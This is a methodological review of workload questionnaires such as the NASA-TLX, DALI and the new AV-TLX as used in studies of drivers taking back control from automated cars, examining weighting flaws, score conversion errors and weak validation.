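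The questionnaire was more sensitive when the same people rated different conditions. In *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* (2020), Said, Gozdzik and colleagues analysed 1,160 forms from 128 hospital staff who interpreted patient data on a screen. Scores were higher when the researchers distracted participants with arithmetic and lower when participants answered correctly. They averaged 14 points lower with new graphic displays than with conventional ones. Said and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire is reliable for such tasks. However, they invented the new displays, and they acknowledge that a true validation would include measures such as heart rate.

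In their data, staff in Frankfurt gave scores about 8 points lower than staff in Zurich, perhaps because the Frankfurt staff had more experience. A gap of that size between two groups of drivers could hide an effect of takeover type or be mistaken for one.

### Why the top subscale gets a third of the weight

*Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021) explains a flaw in the weighted version's paired comparisons. Answering all 15 comparisons consistently produces a strict ranking of the subscales, in which the first wins five comparisons, the second four, and so on down to none. In rank order, the weights are therefore always 33%, 27%, 20%, 13%, 7% and 0%, regardless of the respondent or task.

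Temporal demand can get no more than a third of the weight, even if a driver thinks time pressure was almost the only source of load in an emergency takeover. A driver who thinks it mattered only slightly more than mental demand gives it the same weight. The subscale ranked last gets a weight of zero, even if it mattered nearly as much as the others.

The form also doesn't allow ties, so a driver who wanted to give temporal demand, mental demand and effort equal weight would have to choose temporal demand over mental demand, mental demand over effort, and effort over temporal demand. Researchers could easily mistake these circular answers for carelessness.

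Virtanen and colleagues had 20 fighter pilots weight the subscales with the original method and two alternatives. In one alternative, called Swing, the pilots gave the most important subscale 100 points and the others up to 100 points each. In the other, the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), they rated how much more important one subscale was than another in each of the 15 pairs. Sixteen of the pilots then rated their load after a total of 715 simulated missions. The same ratings produced these averages:

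| Way of combining the ratings | Average score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 50.3 |
| AHP weights | 49.9 |
| Swing weights | 47.0 |
| Raw average | 43.0 |

With the original method, 17 pilots gave a subscale the maximum weight of 33%. For 16 of them, the highest AHP weight exceeded that limit, reaching up to 48%, which suggests that the limit distorted their answers. But when the same 17 used Swing, their highest weights were only 20% to 29%. Virtanen and colleagues recommend both alternatives, although the two sets of results conflict on whether the original limit is too low. Both alternatives allow ties and larger differences between weights, but this experiment cannot show which weights are correct.

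Leaving out the weights does not solve the problem either. Virtanen and colleagues consider the raw TLX justified only if researchers know in advance that the subscales matter about equally, which is unlikely in a takeover. Researchers often defend the raw score by citing its high correlation with the weighted one, but Virtanen and colleagues find that correlation unsurprising because the original method keeps the weights within a narrow range. The 7-point gap between the scores in their data also shows that a high correlation does not make the two interchangeable.

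Babaei and colleagues recommend the raw version over the weighted one, citing Nygren's finding that the paired comparisons added little. The comparisons can also annoy people. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) used an online survey to measure the load of filling in the NASA-TLX itself. The full version was slightly more demanding than a shortened one, mainly because people found the procedure frustrating, not because it took longer. In a takeover experiment with 16 trials, repeating the comparisons each time would mean 240 choices per driver, and the resulting frustration could affect how drivers rate the next takeover.

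### Which subscales to leave out

Researchers might drop the physical demand subscale if there is little physical demand to measure. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, tested this on 711 sets of ratings, evidently from nearly the same pilots and missions as *Weight watchers*. Physical demand averaged only 14 out of 100. The average of the other five subscales had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the raw average of all six. The correlation was 0.83 when the average included only mental demand, temporal demand and frustration.

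The correlation of 0.98 partly reflects overlap, because the five subscales make up most of the total they are used to predict. It shows that dropping physical demand barely changes which missions score highest, but it doesn't show that either version measures workload. Mansikka and Virtanen call for comparisons with physiological and performance measures. Dropping the subscale would also raise the pilots' average raw score from about 43 to 49, going by the published averages.

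The physical demand rating is probably unnecessary for takeovers where the driver only presses a button and changes lanes. It could matter when the car's steering guidance resists the driver, as in the 2020 Leeds experiment, or when the driver first has to put down a magazine, as in Southampton.

The fighter data also show why a single total score can mislead. A principal component analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, put mental demand, temporal demand and frustration in one group and performance and effort in another. In Wang and colleagues' takeover data, effort was grouped with mental demand, temporal demand and frustration. A short form that works for fighter pilots may therefore leave out something important for drivers.

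In *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022) replaced the frustration subscale with emotional demand, and the performance subscale with the demand of monitoring one's own performance. The second change could help in takeover research. A driver who brakes safely but has to check constantly whether the car is still in its lane would rate their performance as good, which lowers the workload score. With the new item, the checking would count as load.

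### Crashes, rounding and the reversed scale

The performance item is affected most by what happens after the takeover. Suppose a driver who avoids an obstacle rates performance at 30, and one who hits it rates performance at 90. Even if their other five ratings are identical, the crash raises the raw score by 10 points, which is more than most of the differences between types of takeover or time budgets in the experiments. The other ratings may also change, because, as Babaei and colleagues point out, failing at a task can make it seem more demanding in hindsight.

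Removing drives that ended in a crash would leave out the hardest takeovers. Researchers could instead report how many drivers crashed in each condition and give the performance ratings separately, so that readers can check whether the other subscales also differ.

The reversed performance scale is another source of error. In the dissertation *Tipping the Scales*, Taylor (2026) found that it confuses people and leads to wrong answers. The paper by Gomaa and colleagues is inconsistent about which end of the scale means good performance, so their drivers may have been unsure too. An experimenter could catch some of these errors by asking drivers afterwards whether the takeover went well and comparing their answers with their marks on the scale.

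Taylor also found that the response format and the rounding of answers significantly changed the distribution of ratings, and that the format may affect which results are significant. *Design Matters* (2025), a conference paper, warns that the lack of standards for scale design and rounding may bias results. Many people answer between two marks, which are 5 points apart. If one laboratory rounds such answers up and another rounds to the nearest mark, their averages can differ by up to 2.5 points, which is nearly as large as the effect of the time budget in Wuhan. Within one experiment the same rule applies to every condition, so rounding mostly affects comparisons between studies.

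Babaei and colleagues found two versions of the form on NASA's own website, one with ends marked "low" and "high" and the other "very low" and "very high". They also cite an experiment in which people gave higher ratings on a computer than on paper. The takeover researchers used tablets, spoken answers, ten-point scales and 21-mark lines, so converting every score to a 100-point scale does not make the scores comparable.

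### Rating a few seconds from memory

Workload changes from moment to moment, but a driver has to rate it with a single mark. Babaei and colleagues describe a scheme by Xie and Salvendy that distinguishes peak workload (the highest level reached), average workload and accumulated workload (the average multiplied by the duration). Xie and Salvendy think that ratings reflect all three, but how much each contributes is unknown.

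The choice matters a great deal for takeovers. A five-minute drive might have a load of 20 throughout, except during a ten-second takeover, when the load is 50 if the takeover is discretionary and 90 if it is mandatory. The peaks would then differ by 40 points, but the averages would be 21.0 and 22.3. If ratings vary as much as they did in Toronto, detecting that 1.3-point difference would take thousands of drivers. Accumulated workload would also rise if the drive lasted longer, even with the same takeover.

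If drivers in Toronto rated their average workload, their similar ratings provide almost no information about the takeovers, but if they rated the peak, the ratings are good evidence that mandatory takeovers were not much harder. Matthews and colleagues think that peaks and unexpected moments can disproportionately influence the workload a person remembers. That would favour the peak interpretation, but Toronto drivers in the mandatory condition expected a request, so the takeover may have stood out less than on a real road.

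People may also judge a task against the ones they have already rated. In an online experiment, Li had 96 people do an easy and a harder memory task and fill in the raw TLX, sometimes while seeing their previous answer. Many participants reported that they compared tasks and tried to be consistent. Seeing their previous answer made rating easier, but the difference between their ratings of the two tasks seemed to shrink slightly. Drivers who rate many takeovers in a row probably make similar comparisons from memory. This helps them rank the takeovers, but an unusually easy first takeover could affect all the later ratings.

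An earlier task does not always distort the rating of the next one. In the typing experiment, Babaei and colleagues had participants do an easy or a hard memory task before typing, and told them to rate only the typing. The average raw score was 49.9 after the easy memory task and 50.6 after the hard one (p = .49). This is some evidence against the idea that the Villanova drivers rated takeovers as easier because they had just done a demanding memory task, since a contrast effect as large as the Villanova differences would probably have shown up in the typing scores. But the typing took long enough for people to judge it on its own, whereas a takeover directly follows the earlier task and lasts only seconds.

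Separate ratings of the takeover and the automated stretch would show which of the two dominates a rating of the entire drive. If drivers rated temporal demand for the entire drive about the same as for the takeover, when demand peaks, existing scores would be more informative about takeovers than they seem. If the rating for the entire drive were close to that for the automated stretch, most published scores would measure the wait before the takeover request.

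## AV-TLX, a questionnaire written for automated vehicles

*AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues, 2025) introduced a questionnaire for Level 3 cars that separates the workload of a takeover from that of the drive before it by asking different questions about each. Of the 19 questions, seven concern the takeover and 13 concern automated driving, with one counted in both groups.

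In a test with 25 students, answers to the takeover questions averaged 3.2 on a seven-point scale. Mosaferchi and colleagues equate this to about 45 out of 100, but the scale starts at 1, so the equivalent is about 37. Each student filled in the questionnaire only once, so the test cannot show whether scores rise when a takeover is harder. Several takeover questions also make little sense if the driver chose to take over.

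### Earlier versions for drivers

Researchers at the French transport research institute INRETS had already adapted the NASA-TLX to driving in the 1990s, as the Driving Activity Load Index (DALI). *Driver's Behavior and Workload Assessment for New In-Vehicle Technologies Design* (Pauzié, Manzano and Dapzol, 2007) explains the changes. The DALI omits physical demand because controlling a modern car takes an experienced driver little physical effort. It also omits performance, because researchers can measure it directly and drivers may judge it according to their self-esteem. Mental demand covers both seeing and thinking, so the DALI replaces it with more specific ratings. Its six factors are effort of attention, visual demand, auditory demand, temporal demand, interference with driving, and situational stress.

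Pauzié and colleagues tested the DALI on real roads in four situations designed to differ in difficulty. In the two harder situations, drivers navigated from a memorised paper map or dealt with a complex on-board display. In the two easier ones, they followed a navigation system or a human co-pilot. Overall scores differed significantly between the situations, and the separate ratings helped explain why. With the paper map, for example, overall load was high but auditory demand was very low.

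A more recent experiment suggests that the DALI is better at detecting how much drivers have to see than how much they have to think. In *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* (Bend, Gödker and colleagues, 2026), 50 people drove through simple and complex scenes in a simulator. DALI scores were higher in the complex scenes, and higher scores went with shorter fixations (the pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot). Other research associates short fixations with visual load and long ones with mental effort. If Bend and colleagues are right, the DALI could underestimate the workload of a takeover on an empty road, where the driver has little to look at but must quickly decide what to do.

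Mosaferchi and colleagues object that neither the NASA-TLX nor the DALI specifically covers the tasks that automation has introduced. A Level 3 driver has to respond to takeover requests, may want to concentrate on something else between them, and has to make sense of what the car is doing.

### How the researchers wrote the 19 questions

Mosaferchi and colleagues searched the literature for factors that affect workload in automated vehicles. They sorted these factors under the subscales of the NASA-TLX and the DALI and added new subscales for those that did not fit, ending with nine categories. Seven experts reduced these to eight over three sessions, and the researchers wrote 23 questions. Nine other experts then judged whether each question was necessary, relevant, simple and clear, and 19 questions remained after revision.

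The cut-off was a content validity ratio of 0.78. This ratio compares the number of experts who consider a question essential with half the panel, and runs from −1 to 1. If eight of nine experts do, the ratio is (8 − 4.5) / 4.5, or 0.78. The experts largely agreed that the questions belonged in the questionnaire, but their agreement does not show that drivers understand the questions as intended.

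Respondents answer each question on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The subscales, with the averages from the test, are:

| Subscale | Questions (takeover questions) | What they ask about | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 2 (1) | Discomfort when taking over, cramped space | 2.96 |
| Frustration | 2 (1) | Having a minor role, repeated takeover requests | 3.20 |
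| Personal performance | 2 (1) | Concentrating on other activities, taking over without strain | 3.16 |
| Contextual stress | 3 (1) | Bad weather or roads, long journeys, trust in the sensors | 3.30 |
| Temporal demand | 1 (1) | Having enough time to take over | 2.80 |
| Visual, vocal and tactile demand | 4 (0) | The car's displays, voice and touch signals | 3.29 |
| High-level interaction | 2 (0) | Whether the car's decisions are clear and its driving style suits the driver | 3.24 |
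| Safety concerns | 3 (2) | Other tasks behind the wheel, an emergency stop button, low awareness at the request | 3.12 |

The published total of 3.17 is the average of the 19 questions, not of the eight subscales. Temporal demand therefore makes up about 5% of the total, compared with 17% in the raw TLX, while questions about the car's displays and signals make up 21%. A driver who felt extremely rushed during a takeover but was otherwise comfortable would get a low total.

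Many of the questions ask about causes of load rather than its amount. The only question on temporal demand is "Having enough time to do take-over reduced my mental load." A driver who found the takeover exhausting could agree because it would have been worse with less time. Another could disagree because the takeover was so easy that extra time made no difference. Under the intended scoring, the first driver would be recorded as having the lower load. Seven of the 19 questions similarly ask whether something reduced load.

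One of the takeover questions is more direct: "I took back control of the car as required, without feeling any mental strain." But a driver who felt no strain and took over too late might not know whether to agree.

### One questionnaire for three takeovers

The 25 students had an average age of 27, and only two had used an automated vehicle on a real road. Each spent 15 minutes in a simulator at the University of Salerno in Italy, alternating between three automated stretches and three manual ones. While the car drove, they worked on a Rubik's cube puzzle on a tablet. The first takeover came in daylight with 30 seconds' warning from the car, the second at night with 5 seconds' warning, and the third in fog at night with a minute's warning. After leaving the simulator, the students filled in the AV-TLX and then the NASA-TLX.

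These takeovers differed greatly in how much warning drivers got, but each student gave only one set of answers for all three. If the students had answered the takeover questions after each takeover, Mosaferchi and colleagues could have checked whether the score was highest after the shortest warning, although the light and weather also differed between takeovers.

The separate scores for takeovers and automated driving did not differ much either. The published averages imply that the 13 questions on automated driving averaged between 3.0 and 3.5, close to the 3.2 for takeovers. The two may have been about equally demanding, or the students may have answered according to their general opinion of the automated car, which would make the scores similar however demanding the takeovers were.

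### Converting 3.2 to a score out of 100

To convert a score to a scale from 0 to 100, one first has to subtract the lowest possible score:

converted score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible) × 100

For the takeover questions, this is (3.2 − 1) / (7 − 1) × 100, or about 37. The standard deviation of 0.89 becomes 0.89 / 6 × 100, or about 15. Mosaferchi and colleagues evidently divided 3.2 by 7, which gives 46. But they describe a minimum total of 19 points for 19 questions, so the lowest possible average is 1, not 0. Dividing by 7 therefore gives 14 out of 100 to a driver who reports the lowest load on every question, and 57 to one exactly in the middle.

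Dividing by the highest score would be easier to recognize as a mistake on a scale with negative numbers. In *Discriminative Capabilities of Eye Gaze Measures for Cognitive Load Evaluation*, drivers rated the six NASA-TLX items, reworded for driving, from −4 to 4. Dividing those ratings by the highest score would make a middle rating of 0 mean no load.

With the correct conversion, the total AV-TLX score of 3.17 in the Salerno test becomes 36 instead of 45. The raw NASA-TLX score averaged 41.8, so the AV-TLX score is about 6 points lower rather than 3 points higher.

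Even a correct conversion does not make the scores equivalent. *Percentage of possible score range* (2024), a guide to rescaling, warns that the method assumes the best and worst scores on different questionnaires represent the same states. The NASA-TLX runs from low to high demand, while the AV-TLX runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement. A driver may strongly agree that fog added to the load because they are certain it did, even though it added very little.

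Some AV-TLX questions describe high load and others low load, so researchers have to reverse the scores for one set before averaging. The published questionnaire marks the high-load questions for reversal, which would make a high score mean *low* load. It also marks one low-load question, about the car's voice, apparently by mistake.

Mosaferchi and colleagues probably did not follow the printed scoring instructions, because their scores rose with the NASA-TLX scores. Anyone who does follow them would get a takeover score of 4.8 from the same answers instead of 3.2. A score of 4.8, if read as load, would be 63 on a 100-point scale.

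### The comparison with scores of 59 and 49

Mosaferchi and colleagues compare their takeover score with two earlier ones. The higher comes from Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring drivers' takeover performance in varying levels of automation*, and the lower from Yoon and Ji (2019), in *Non-driving-related tasks, workload, and takeover performance in highly automated driving contexts*:

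| Experiment | Original score | Conversion by Mosaferchi and colleagues | Conversion from the true minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaferchi and colleagues | 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7 | 45 | 37 |
| Lu, Zhai and colleagues | 12.48 on a 21-mark form | 59 | 57 or 62 |
| Yoon and Ji | 49 on a scale from 0 to 100 | 49 | 49 |

The middle row has two possible values, neither of them 59, because researchers can number the 21 marks from 1 to 21 or from 0 to 20, as in *Mind the road*, another driving study.

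Mosaferchi and colleagues describe 59 as slightly higher than their own result and 49 as similar. After correction, the gaps are at least 20 points and 12 points. With 25 drivers, the 95% confidence interval for the AV-TLX takeover score is about 31 to 43, so chance variation among the students would not easily explain even the smaller gap.

The drivers were doing different things, so the gaps do not show that the AV-TLX is wrong. In the experiment by Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 21 people drove in five modes with three levels of a cognitive task. They reported less load in automated driving than in manual driving, even when the automated drive included a takeover request. If the score of 12.48 comes from an automated drive, manual driving must have scored higher, so the whole experiment may have been demanding. Yoon and Ji found that workload depended on what drivers had been doing before the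 takeover, and the score of 49 is for drivers who had been using a smartphone.

For the same reason, matching scores would not have validated the questionnaire. Mosaferchi and colleagues also note that their NASA-TLX average of about 42 matches the ratings that inexperienced drivers gave for a complex road scenario in the Dutch Tesla experiment. The match may mean that the simulated drive was about as demanding as that scenario, but it provides no information about the AV-TLX. They conclude that studies mixing manual and automated driving often produce scores of 40 to 50, but their corrected AV-TLX total no longer falls in that range.

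### How much of the questionnaire has support

The best evidence for the AV-TLX is its correlation of 0.6 with the raw TLX among 25 students. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.27 to 0.80. Part of the correlation could also come from a general tendency to give high or low ratings.

The physical demand subscales of the two questionnaires correlated at 0.58 and the frustration subscales at 0.59, but the correlations for temporal demand and performance were almost exactly zero. Mosaferchi and colleagues consider this logical, because the AV-TLX covers time for the takeover while the NASA-TLX covers time pressure in general. That may be true, but if agreement counts as evidence that the new questionnaire works, and disagreement as evidence that it measures something new, no correlation could have counted against the AV-TLX.

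The questionnaire had a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability, of 0.86. Alpha increases with the correlation between answers to different questions and with the number of questions. For 19 questions, an alpha of 0.86 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.24. Seven questions with the same average correlation would have an alpha of about 0.69, just below the usual minimum of 0.7. Mosaferchi and colleagues recommend using the takeover questions alone but don't report a separate alpha for them.

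The review *Mental workload and driving* lists seven criteria for a workload measure, including sensitivity to changes in task difficulty and the ability to identify what caused a change in workload. It is unknown whether the AV-TLX meets either of these two criteria, because the Salerno test did not compare tasks of different difficulty. The DALI has passed such a test, though not with takeovers.

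Takeover researchers do not seem to have adopted the AV-TLX. The University of Salerno's catalogue lists one Scopus citation for the version published by Mosaferchi, Villecco and Naddeo (2025). Azimi and colleagues still used the NASA-TLX in their Villanova experiment in 2026.

### Questions that assume a request

None of the 19 questions covers whether the driver chose to take over or had to. An experimenter knows this anyway, but a driver who took over voluntarily, without any request, has no good way to answer three of the takeover questions. These are about repeated requests from the car, the load that the request caused, and taking back control "as required".

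Suppose a driver finds a mandatory and a discretionary takeover equally demanding, and all seven takeover questions score 3 after the mandatory one. After the discretionary takeover, the driver gives the same answers except to the two questions about requests, and strongly disagrees with those because there were no requests. The average falls from 3 to 2.43, a drop of nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale, although the workload was the same. If the driver instead marks the neutral 4 for both, the average rises to 3.29, an increase of about 5 points. Either change could be larger than a real difference between the two types of takeover.

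Without the three questions, only four would remain, about physical discomfort, bad conditions, having enough time and an emergency stop button. The question about time also fits poorly when the driver has no deadline. The general wording of the NASA-TLX is therefore an advantage for comparing discretionary and mandatory takeovers, because drivers can answer all six of its items after either kind.
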